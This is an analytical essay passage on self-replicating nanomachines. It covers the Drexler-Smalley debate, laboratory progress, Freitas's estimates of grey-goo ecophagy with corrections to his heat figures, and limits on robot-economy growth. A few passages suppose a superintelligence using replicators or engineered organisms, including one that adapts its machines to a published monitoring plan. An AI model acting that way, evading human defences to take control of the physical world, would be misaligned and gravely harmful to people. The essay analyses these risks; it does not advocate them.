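| Drexler's desktop factory, 1992 | About an hour | Small organic molecules in solution |
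| Phoenix's nanofactory | Less than a day | Purified feedstock, power, cooling |

Algae are the only replicators in the table that both exist and live on what they find outdoors. The designs need chemicals that another industry has to produce.

This makes accidental runaway self-replication very unlikely. Phoenix and Drexler saw a greater danger in weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. The dependence on supplies would do little to protect workers, because nanofactories could multiply without human labor once machines also ran the chemical plants and power stations. A safe design also doesn't prevent someone from building a dangerous one. Phoenix and Drexler thought that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, and Freitas had called for an international moratorium in 2000. He had estimated how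 quickly free-living machines could consume the biosphere.

### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C60. In 2001 he wrote that "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." He gave two reasons. A tool that moved one atom would also have to control the atoms around it, and there is not enough room for that many "fingers", which are themselves made of atoms. He called this the fat fingers problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one of them might not come off. Freitas and Merkle observe that both are objections to mechanosynthesis and not to self-replication, which bacteria already do.

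In an open letter posted by the Foresight Institute, Drexler said that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes position reactive molecules without picking up single atoms, and that an assembler could do the same. After the letter was published, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men, the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, in 2003.

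Smalley then changed his argument. He agreed that a machine might use something like an enzyme to do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and can make only the sort of materials living things are made of. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, which takes Drexler's side, Drexler replied that this understanding of enzymes was 19 years out of date. Chemists had indeed known since the mid-1980s that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents with very little water.

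The next year Drexler challenged other scientists to defend Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water. In the letter, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he says he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse this argument for them. That counts against the argument about water, but Smalley's conclusions could still be right for other reasons.

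The exchange did not resolve how an assembler could build almost anything. An enzyme usually performs one reaction or a few closely related ones, but such an assembler would need a suitable tool for every kind of bond, and each tool would have to work reliably next to atoms that could also react. Even Phoenix, who favoured the technology, wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet worked out and verified a complete set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes in a solid such as diamond.

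### Jostling and sticking

In *The future of nanotechnology* (*Physics World*, 2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that conditions at the nanoscale are hostile to small versions of ordinary machines, though he did not claim that Drexler's machines broke any law of nature. The Kurzweil Library's summary lists three problems: water is effectively very thick for something so small, surrounding molecules constantly knock it about (Brownian motion), and small parts tend to stick together because they have a large surface area relative to their weight. Jones thought engineers would do better to borrow molecular motors from living things or copy biology's designs, which make use of Brownian motion.

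A simple formula shows how much the jostling matters. Heat makes the tip of a tool wander from its intended position by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness with which the tool resists a push. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so such a tool could usually find the right one. A tip a hundred times softer would wander by 0.2 nanometres and miss regularly. This is why MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* says that a nanoscale arm must be extremely stiff, and recommends diamond. Proteins are much floppier.

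Stiffness is crucial because Drexler hoped for no more than one error in a trillion operations. With a billion atoms per machine, that rate would leave one misplaced atom in every thousand copies. Cells are far less accurate. The biologist who commented on *For FAI* says that about 10 per cent of large proteins contain a wrong amino acid, and that life survives because its parts tolerate mistakes.

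Drexler's factories would also keep their moving parts in a vacuum or an inert gas, so the parts wouldn't have to push through thick liquid. For a sealed nanofactory, this answers part of Jones's objection. It is a weaker answer for a machine in a pond, which must keep taking in molecules from the water while keeping the water itself out of its workings.

Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied to a later article by Jones that his points were well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers". ("Diamondoid" means made of diamond or similarly stiff materials.) One such challenge, described in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, is that the outer atoms of a very small ball of diamond tend to rearrange themselves into graphite, which would ruin a precise part. A commenter offers adamantane as a counterexample.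 This ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice, with hydrogen attached all round, can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. The problem therefore has a solution for at least one molecule, though adamantane, unlike an assembler, has no moving parts and doesn't have to build anything.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist who did experiments in this area, criticized both sides. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports his view that Smalley misunderstood key parts of the proposal. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen his materials carefully and cleverly in *Nanosystems*, but could not see why anyone would claim that the same methods work for practically every element. This is a serious limit for a replicator, because a machine that can work only with diamond must get everything else it needs from elsewhere.

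### Chemistry that is hard to calculate

A superintelligence might get around these problems by designing the machines on a computer. *For FAI*, an essay by a materials scientist, doubts this because the Schrödinger equation, which governs atoms and electrons, becomes much harder to solve with every particle added. If each particle has two possible states, an exact description in the worst case doubles in size with each one. Fifty particles then need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. The essay compares designing a nanoassembler to building any chosen LEGO model by shaking the bin while blindfolded.

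Engineers rarely need an exact solution. *Nanosystems* relies on stiff, regular structures because approximate methods work well on them, and its computers use sliding rods because Drexler could analyse those more easily than electronics. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, as evidence that a hard problem was easier than anyone expected. The example is encouraging, but AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has a comparable collection of mechanosynthetic reactions. An AI would probably have to run many mechanosynthesis experiments first.

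The US National Academies examined the question at the request of Congress. Phoenix presented his case to the organisers in February 2005, and the committee published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing might perform, but judged that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would be possible or how fast, efficient and error-prone the systems would be. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The review neither refuted Drexler, as Smalley had wanted, nor endorsed Drexler's figures, and it still seems a fair description of the evidence.

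### What evolution could not reach

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that four billion years of evolution could have failed to produce much better molecular machines even if they are possible, because natural selection is slow and can reach only designs close to existing ones. A gene that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a whole population. In a population of 100,000, a gene that succeeds takes about 768 generations to do so. Improvements that require several changes at once are harder still. If an organ depends on five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five.

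The same reasoning explains why life depends on weak materials. Folded proteins hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A small mutation can therefore alter a protein slightly and sometimes improve it, whereas a tightly bonded structure would be less likely to change in a useful way. Yudkowsky and Soares think strong materials were too hard to evolve, except in special cases such as bone. Engineers do not need every intermediate version to work, and they have built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

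Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to show how large the gap might be. The cell is a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank one micron across, filled with gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural blood cells of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the exact design would run into trouble, but they claim that some other design could probably come close.

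This is good evidence that biology leaves room for improvement in strength, speed and storage, but weaker evidence that it does so in copying. Aircraft, steel and computer chips all outperform their natural counterparts, yet each needs a worldwide supply chain and none can copy itself. Bacteria have been under intense pressure to copy themselves quickly for billions of years. In the discussion of *For FAI*, a commenter repeats a physics professor's joke that grey goo already exists and is called bacteria, and argues that since bacteria have not torn the planet apart, machines no better than living cells would not do so either. Another replies that industrial machines copying themselves at bacterial speed could take a planet apart in a few decades if someone supplied them with electricity and purified materials and organised the work like a mine.

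*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute may not matter. It suggests that even if biology is close to the best possible at small scales, an AI could design living things that build large machines, with the plans stored in their DNA, which can hold about 215 petabytes per gram. A commenter adds that small animals can double their numbers in one to three days and might serve as cheap biological robots under remote control. Others object that the creatures would have to combine into larger bodies without overheating, or show abilities that no fruit fly has ever had. If living machines fail too, the essay's fallback is ordinary robot factories, for which it cites Carl Feynman's doubling time of about five weeks.

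That last, weaker claim is the most convincing part of the essay. Slow replicators can fill a planet too, so human jobs would not be safe for ever even if Drexler's machines could not be built, but governments and workers would have more time to respond.

### The laboratory record

Experimenters can move single atoms, but they have built very little with them. By 2005, according to Phoenix, one group had used electricity to arrange silicon atoms in flat patterns automatically. Another had pulled single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface at room temperature. A third had removed and replaced silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, the closest of the three to Drexler's idea. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) planned to start his experiments by repeating other researchers' removal and replacement of silicon atoms, in an ultra-high vacuum at 78 degrees above absolute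 zero. He called his three-month schedule very ambitious.

Work on diamond has been harder. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* who has followed it since the 1990s says that Freitas and Merkle's project struggled for a long time and then petered out because diamond-like surfaces were so unpleasant to work with. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviews the research in more detail, with help from Moriarty on the experiments. titotal is a computational physicist and a sceptic, but presents the review as a test of one imagined weapon, not a refutation of AI risk in general.

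These instruments would be too slow to copy anything. At ten atoms a second, a microscope would need about three years of uninterrupted, perfect work to assemble Drexler's billion-atom replicator. Arrays of tips could shorten that time, but nobody has a list of the operations they would have to carry out.

Protein design has advanced much faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. The other winners, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, developed AlphaFold. Researchers can now choose a shape, use AI to generate a chain of amino acids that should fold into it, and order the matching DNA. Bacteria or yeast then make the protein with their ordinary ribosomes. In 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the genomes produced working viruses. These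 viruses have low closure because they multiply only inside a living cell, whose ribosomes make their proteins.

Synthetic cells come closest to a replicator. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome with only 473 genes, the smallest of any organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They put it into a living bacterium, which supplied the first ribosomes and membrane. The resulting cells doubled in number about every three hours, but they needed a rich supply of ready-made nutrients, and the researchers did not know what 149 of the genes did. By the end of 2025 no laboratory had used lifeless chemicals to build a cell that kept growing and dividing.

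## Freitas's estimate of how fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Nobody can yet build a free-living replicator, but growth rates, energy and heat would limit how fast one could spread. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, used these limits to estimate how long replicators would need to turn the biosphere, all the living things at the Earth's surface, into copies of themselves. He called this *ecophagy*, roughly "eating the environment", though most people know it as grey goo. Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas concluded that waste heat would slow the process to months, but his published figures contain errors that change the answer considerably.

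### Growth without limits

Freitas began by ignoring every obstacle. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass of the population after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, e is about 2.72, and τ, the time constant, is the time in which the population grows by that factor. He started with one machine of 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, about as heavy as the smallest living cells, and took τ as 100 seconds.

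The supply of carbon limits the total mass of replicators. Freitas estimated that living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg, including 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon. He expected the machines to consist mainly of carbon, so there would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of them, or 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so with a time constant of 100 seconds, the replicators would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

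The doubtful number in this estimate is the copying time of 100 seconds. Freitas used a tenth of the copying time in Drexler's 1986 sketch because his machine would be smaller and would build only copies of itself. Growth from one machine to the final mass takes 109 doublings, which would take about 109 days at the copying time of about a day that Drexler later worked out for his smallest assembler.

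### Spread and scarce elements

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas gives the shortest time in which they could cover the Earth as

t = √(A/N) / v

where A is the Earth's surface area, N the number of evenly spaced starting points and v the speed of travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second from a single place, they would need about 26 days, which Freitas rounds up to 30. A hundred starting points would cut this to about three days and a million to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which would begin in one place, much more than it would slow someone who could start in many places at once.

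Shortages of particular elements are harder to overcome. Freitas took three machine parts that other designers had worked out on paper and compared their composition with that of the Earth's crust and the human body, which he used to represent living matter. Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need. It makes up 3.65 to 7.98 per cent of the parts but only 0.197 per cent of the body, and even less of the crust. Machines that had to collect so much sulphur would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy themselves. In the worst case, the 100 seconds become 4,100 and the two hours three and a half days.

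Sulphur might limit the total mass of replicators as well as how fast they multiply. On these figures, all living things contain about 10^13 kg of sulphur, enough for less than a quarter of the 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines. The rest would have to come from soil, rock or seawater. But the shortage depends on the machines' design. Freitas thought a careful choice of materials could probably avoid the milder shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine, and the same may be true of sulphur.

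### Why living things and not rock

Living things contain only a small part of the carbon near the Earth's surface, as Freitas's inventory shows.

| Where the carbon is | Amount (kg) | Compared with living things |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1 |
| Atmosphere | 5.2 × 10^14 | 0.5 |
| Petroleum | 1–3 × 10^14 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10^16 | 9–18 |
| Methane beneath the seabed | 1–2 × 10^16 | 9–18 |
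| Dissolved in the oceans | 3.8 × 10^16 | 35 |
| Carbonates in the crust | about 10^19 | about 9,000 |

(The amount for the atmosphere should be nearer 8 × 10^14 kg. Freitas treated a concentration by volume as if it were by weight.)

Freitas expected replicators to eat living things because these supply both carbon and energy. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter but only 0.032 per cent of the Earth's crust, and most rock has already reacted with oxygen, so there is little in it to burn. The rock's natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Coal and oil hold energy, but machines deep underground would have no oxygen to burn them with.

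On land, by contrast, each square metre carries about 10 kg of living matter, which could yield about 10^8 joules. Sunlight would take at least ten working days to deliver as much energy. Oxygen would not run short either, because burning a mass of sugar equal to that of the whole biosphere would use only 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

This reasoning holds only for machines that must get their energy from the material they consume. Replicators with their own power supply, such as solar panels or a reactor, could use rock as raw material and would not need forests in particular. Freitas's results therefore do not apply to an industry that supplies its own electricity.

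### The heat balance

Building a machine releases heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

P + S = 4πR²εσT⁴

On the left, P is the power that the replicators release and S is the sunlight, 1.75 × 10^17 watts. On the right, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas chose 0.97, the value for soot. The right-hand side is therefore about 2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴ watts. Without replicators, the equation gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C.

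If the replicators can let the Earth warm to 300 K (27 °C), it will radiate 2.27 × 10^17 watts. Subtracting the sunlight leaves 5.2 × 10^16 watts for waste heat. Freitas assumed that the machines would release 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, and he used a total of 5 × 10^23 joules for the last doubling. Releasing that much heat at 5.2 × 10^16 watts would take 9.6 million seconds, which he rounds to 10 million, or nearly four months.

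With a time constant of 100 seconds, the replicators would reach the heat limit in less than two hours, at a total mass of 5 × 10^10 kg, only 0.001 per cent of the mass of the biosphere. They would then be releasing all the heat that a 300 K Earth could shed. After that they could add mass only at a constant rate, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimates that they would need about seven more months to consume the rest of the biosphere.

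So heat, rather than carbon or oxygen, is the binding constraint in Freitas's main case. A planet's ability to shed heat is a fixed factor, like its land, and people depend on it too. At an average of 300 K, Earth would be 12 °C warmer than it is now.

### What the twenty months cover

Freitas's best-known result is that replicators would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by about 4 °C. He chose 4 °C because he thought climatologists would immediately notice anything larger. In the equation, the temperature rises from 281 K to 285 K, which allows about 10^16 watts of waste heat. Dividing 5 × 10^23 joules by that gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months.

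But this is the time for the last doubling alone. At a constant rate, the last doubling adds half of the final mass, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so all the doublings together take about twice as long as the last. Freitas says this later in the paper, and his figure of seven months for 300 K already includes the factor of two. Calculated the same way, the 4 °C run would take 38 months.

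Freitas makes a larger error in the opposite direction. His 5 × 10^23 joules would build 5 × 10^15 kg of machines in the last doubling, as much as all living things weigh, but he had calculated that there was enough carbon for only 1.2 × 10^15 kg in total. The energy is also five times what he says the whole biosphere would release if it burned. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building 1.2 × 10^15 kg takes 1.2 × 10^23 joules, half of it in the last doubling, so the times shrink by a factor of about eight.

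| Temperature allowed | Last doubling, as Freitas calculates it | Whole heat-limited phase, same energy | Whole phase, with carbon for 1.2 × 10^15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 19 months | 38 months | 4½ months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | nearly 4 months | 7 months | 4 weeks |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 16 days | 1 month | 4 days |

Even the corrected total slightly exceeds the energy in the biosphere, so machines this wasteful would run out of fuel and carbon at about the same time.

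### Less wasteful machines

All these times are proportional to the heat released per kilogram, and the assumed 100 megajoules drew the sharpest criticism. The programmer Hal Finney, in a mailing-list review titled *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), pointed out that Drexler had meant the figure for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy. Anyone who wanted replicators to spread quickly or unnoticed would try to save it. Plants use 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, by Freitas's estimate, and Drexler thought 0.1 might be possible in theory. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules the seven months would fall to about three weeks. With the corrected mass as well, they would fall to less than three days, so Drexler's "matter of days" no longer looks exaggerated.

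Freitas used the higher figure because he expected early designs to be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter, and he knew of no design that came near 0.1 megajoules. But no law of physics requires 100 megajoules. Burning enough sugar to contain a kilogram of carbon releases about 40 megajoules, while burning a kilogram of diamond releases about 33, so turning the sugar into diamond need not consume any energy overall. Heat would still limit how fast replicators could consume the biosphere, but how strict that limit is depends on engineering that nobody has done.

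Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, raised a different objection. Freitas calculated the heat from turning all living matter into machines, but killing it takes much less energy. McCluskey thought that destruction might therefore spread about ten times as fast as the heat calculation suggests. For anyone who cares about the biosphere, the time until it dies matters more than the time until all of it has been converted.

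### The missing greenhouse effect

Freitas's heat balance omits the greenhouse effect and the Earth's reflection of about 31 per cent of incoming sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), on the waste heat of growing civilisations, includes both in a similar balance. The two omissions nearly cancel for today's climate, so Freitas's equation gives 281 K for an Earth without replicators, slightly below the actual 288 K.

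They do not cancel when replicators add heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so a given amount of waste heat warms the surface more than the equation suggests. Freitas acknowledges that greenhouse gases would amplify the warming. He adds that an emissivity of 0.69, closer to the Earth's actual value, would lengthen the last doubling by about 40 per cent. But with 0.69 in his equation, sunlight alone heats the Earth to 306 K, so a limit of 300 K leaves no room for waste heat.

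Climate scientists usually estimate that about 4 watts of extra heating per square metre would eventually warm the Earth by 3 °C. By that rule, about 5 watts per square metre would cause 4 °C of warming, while Freitas's equation allows 20. Replicators that kept to 5 watts per square metre would need about a year and a half for the whole conversion at 100 megajoules per kilogram. This is close to his 20 months, but only because one error happens to offset another. A year earlier, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) had used a stricter limit, taking 10^15 watts, or 2 watts per square metre, as a fairly liberal upper limit for the heat from all human machinery.

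Stronger heating could leave the Earth unable to radiate as much energy as it receives. Freitas's equation comes close to what *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) calls the black body upper limit, the most that any planet with a given surface temperature can radiate. A thick, moist atmosphere radiates less than this, and its output eventually stops rising as the surface warms. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts this limit at 280 to 310 watts per square metre for a planet of the Earth's mass. The Earth already absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and Freitas's 300 K case would add 102, taking the total above the limit. If the heating continued, the surface would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated.

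Freitas's equation describes a planet that has had time to settle at a new temperature, which would take far longer than a few months because the oceans can absorb an enormous amount of heat. He calculated that 10^23 joules, spread evenly through the sea and the top kilometre of land, would warm them by about 0.01 °C. If the same heat stayed in the living matter and the machines consuming it, their temperature would rise by about 5,000 °C. He expected much of the heat to stay close to where the machines released it, because still air is a good insulator. By his figures, almost all living matter is on land, so the land would also warm faster than the global average. Over a few months, wind and water would largely determine how hot the machines became.

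### Replicators that live on sunlight

Replicators that ran on sunlight would largely escape the heat limit, because the Earth already absorbs most of the energy they would use, but the supply of light would limit their growth. Freitas considered machines that were made from common elements in rock, covered all the land and captured 30 per cent of the visible light. They would collect about 6 × 10^15 watts. If building each kilogram took 100 megajoules, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of the continents.

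Airborne machines would grow faster. If they could be made from only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thought would be very difficult, they could take all their materials from the air. He calculated that a single machine could multiply in two days into a cloud that kept all sunlight from reaching the ground. This assumes continuous daylight, so nights would roughly double the time. Once the cloud blocked all the light, each new machine could get light only by shading another, and growth would change from exponential to linear. Using up the carbon in the atmosphere would take another 72 days.

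Airborne replicators would threaten people before the carbon ran out, because they would compete with crops for light. This competition is the closest parallel to the shortage in the argument about human workers. In a second message to the mailing list, Finney called the airborne case "an amazingly virulent threat" and hoped that such machines were impossible.

### Would a warning help?

Freitas found these limits reassuring. Fast replicators would produce detectable heat, slow ones would leave time for a response, and very slow ones would consume plants more slowly than they grew back. He estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to outpace regrowth. He recommended that satellites watch the Earth's whole surface for unexplained hot spots, and that researchers develop defences in advance.

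Finney found the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that people would monitor only temperature while replicators consumed most of the living world. People would notice the loss of New York well before the average temperature had risen by 4 °C. This supports Freitas's claim that replicators would be detected, but it undermines his use of the 20-month timetable, since growing slowly would not prevent detection.

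Early detection may also leave less time than it seems. Freitas calculated that replicators on the seabed would warm the water measurably once they weighed about 20 million kg, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon in the oceans. Going from a billionth to all of it takes only 30 doublings, or about six hours of unhindered growth at the time constant of 1,000 seconds he used in this case. Energy constraints would slow the replicators, but the small fraction is not reassuring in itself. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of threats that early detection often fails to contain.

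Freitas proposed defending against the replicators with machines that do not copy themselves, built and stationed beforehand. He thought the defenders would have the advantage, because they could concentrate on fighting while the attackers also had to replicate, and because it is easier to disable a complex machine than to build one. In his most ambitious example, about 10^21 tiny monitors would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney objected that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology, while the attackers in the same paper could not match the efficiency of green plants. Freitas and Merkle quote the computer scientist Bill Joy, who thought such a shield too "outlandishly dangerous" to deploy, and reply that blocking research on defences would leave people with no protection if someone did build the replicators.

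Freitas's case for the defenders assumes that both sides have equal technology. This is plausible if the attacker is a criminal or a hostile state, but much less plausible if it is the superintelligence in the argument about human workers, which could take a published monitoring plan into account when designing its machines. His limits on heat, light and elements would still apply, but his confidence that someone would stop the replicators in time would not.

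### Accident or intent

In 1986, Drexler warned that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident" but did not say how likely that was. In 2000, Freitas thought such an accident "highly unlikely", because he believed such a machine could emerge only from long, purposeful work or from experiments that set out to create artificial life. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went further, claiming in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint that developing molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. No one can be that certain about machines that do not exist, even if nanofactories would make such an accident very unlikely.

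By 2004 Drexler was complaining that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues. The Center also proposed revising his 1986 warning to refer to "criminally irresponsible misuse" instead of accidents. It saw almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but thought that blackmailers might want it and that reckless hobbyists might release it for the challenge, as some people release computer viruses. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, likewise considered accidents a smaller problem than abuse. He compared the response he had in mind to fire services, which keep larger equipment ready for larger fires.

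## A robot economy grown to the Earth's limits

Self-copying factories would face the same limits of sunlight and heat as Freitas's replicators, but they would start from an economy that already uses a great deal of energy. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, some 9,000 times as much, so energy use can double only about 13 times before it equals all of that sunlight. The Sun's total output is another two billion times larger, which allows about 31 more doublings.

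| Doubling time | All sunlight reaching the Earth (13 doublings) | The Sun's whole output (44 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |
| 1 week | 3 months | 10 months |

Most estimates for the first robot factories were around a year or two. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry and also estimates roughly a year for a fully automated economy. The shorter times would need much better technology, and the last entry in the table is hard to believe, since spacecraft take months to cross even the inner solar system.

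Energy use now grows far more slowly. It rose sixfold in the past 75 years, or about two and a half doublings, and by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At 1.7 per cent a year, energy use would equal the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 540 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get about 60 years by assuming growth of 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for AI's use of electricity. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and at that growth rate its use would take decades to catch up with everything else. When Nachtrieb and Smith simulate AI and the rest of the economy separately, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

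Panels on the ground could never collect all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Air and clouds reflect or absorb about half of it, and today's panels turn roughly a fifth of the rest into electricity. Covering all the world's land with them would yield about 5 × 10^15 watts, only eight doublings above present energy use, and would leave no open fields for crops. An electric economy could do more with each watt, because about two-thirds of today's energy supply ends up as wasted heat, but that would add only one or two doublings. The supply of sunlight on land would therefore limit growth several doublings before the theoretical ceiling.

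### How many robots sunlight could run

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the Earth's carrying capacity for robots from the same supply of sunlight. They round it up to 2 × 10^17 watts and assume that robots get 5 per cent of it, or 10^16 watts. If each robot needs 100 watts, about what a human body uses, that is enough for 10^14 robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. It is also a billion times 100,000, their upper limit for the number of humanoids built by May 2025.

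Collecting that five per cent, or 10^16 watts, with today's panels would take nearly twice the Earth's land area. The figure of 100 watts per robot covers only its body. The average person's share of world energy use, which includes factories, transport and heating, is about 2,300 watts. If each robot needed that much, the same power would support about 4 trillion of them. This correction is small under exponential growth because it removes fewer than five of the 30 doublings needed to reach 10^14 robots.

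It takes 30 doublings here and 13 in the table because the starting points differ. A hundred thousand robots at 100 watts each use 10 megawatts, which a few large wind turbines can supply. It would take about 21 doublings for the robots to use as much energy as the whole world uses today, and nine more to reach 10^16 watts.

### Growth that speeds up

At a constant doubling time of one year, 30 doublings take 30 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to quicken because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots become half as costly to make, Davidson and Hadshar reason, they can multiply twice as fast. For the economy as a whole, they use an estimate that costs halve with every three doublings of production. The first three doublings then take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on:

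3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 6 years

| Time since the start | Robots | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 year |
| 3 years | 800,000 | 6 months |
| 4½ years | 6.4 million | 3 months |
| 5¼ years | 51 million | 6½ weeks |
| 5.6 years | 410 million | 3 weeks |
| 5.8 years | 3.3 billion | 11 days |
| 6 years | 10^14 | 9 hours (if there were room) |

The robot population takes three of the six years to reach a million. It roughly matches the number of human workers after 5.8 years and reaches the carrying capacity about two months later. Anyone who waited until robots were common to decide what to do about them would have very little time left.

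Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive case ends with robots doubling in less than a second, but they do not take the shortest doubling times literally. They suggest a limit of days or weeks, based on animals with brains, which might be able to carry out complicated instructions. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A minimum doubling time of one week would barely change the total of six years, but it would stretch the final two months to four. With a six-week minimum, the whole path would take nearly eight years, almost two of them after the robots match the human workforce.

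The energy needed to build solar panels sets a stricter limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that an economy that runs on panels cannot grow faster than they generate the energy used to make them, even if everything else takes no energy. Today's panels need about a year to generate that much. If all their output went into making more panels, their number would double in about eight months. To double every week, they would have to generate that energy in ten days. A square metre of ordinary panel averages perhaps 40 watts, or 35 megajoules over ten days, enough to make about 350 grams of equipment at 100 megajoules per kilogram. A standard glass panel weighs more than 10 kilograms per square metre. Very thin panels might come close to 350 grams per square metre, but they would also have to power the production of all the other machinery.

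The rate of learning is also uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population, which gives a total of 2 to 10 years. The studies they list for chemicals, energy and farming go up to ten doublings, which would give about 17 years. These studies also measure costs rather than building times, and a robot can take just as long to build even if it becomes cheaper because its maker pays less for labour. Six years is therefore near the fast end of what the evidence supports, though even 17 years would be extremely fast by the standards of economic history.

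### The heat limit on industry

In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, in less than two hundred years human industry would release as much heat as the Sun delivers. Growth has since slowed, and the heat from all human energy use now averages 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 added by greenhouse gases from human activity.

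Freitas's heat balance for replicators applies equally to factories. By his simple formula, about 3.7 × 10^17 watts of new heat would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to 100 °C. Energy use would reach that level after about 14 doublings from today's, one more than it would take to reach the sunlight ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith get nearly the same result, but their calculation implies that the surface starts at about −18 °C, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 15 °C, the limit would be reached about one doubling sooner.

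The heat would kill most life on the Earth's surface long before the surface reached 100 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* discusses several earlier thresholds, and its heat balance shows how much power it would take to reach them.

| Average warming | Possible effect | New heat (watts) | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 1.0 × 10^16 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people | 2.2 × 10^16 | 10 |
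| 42 °C | Gradual loss of the oceans to space | 9 × 10^16 | 12 |
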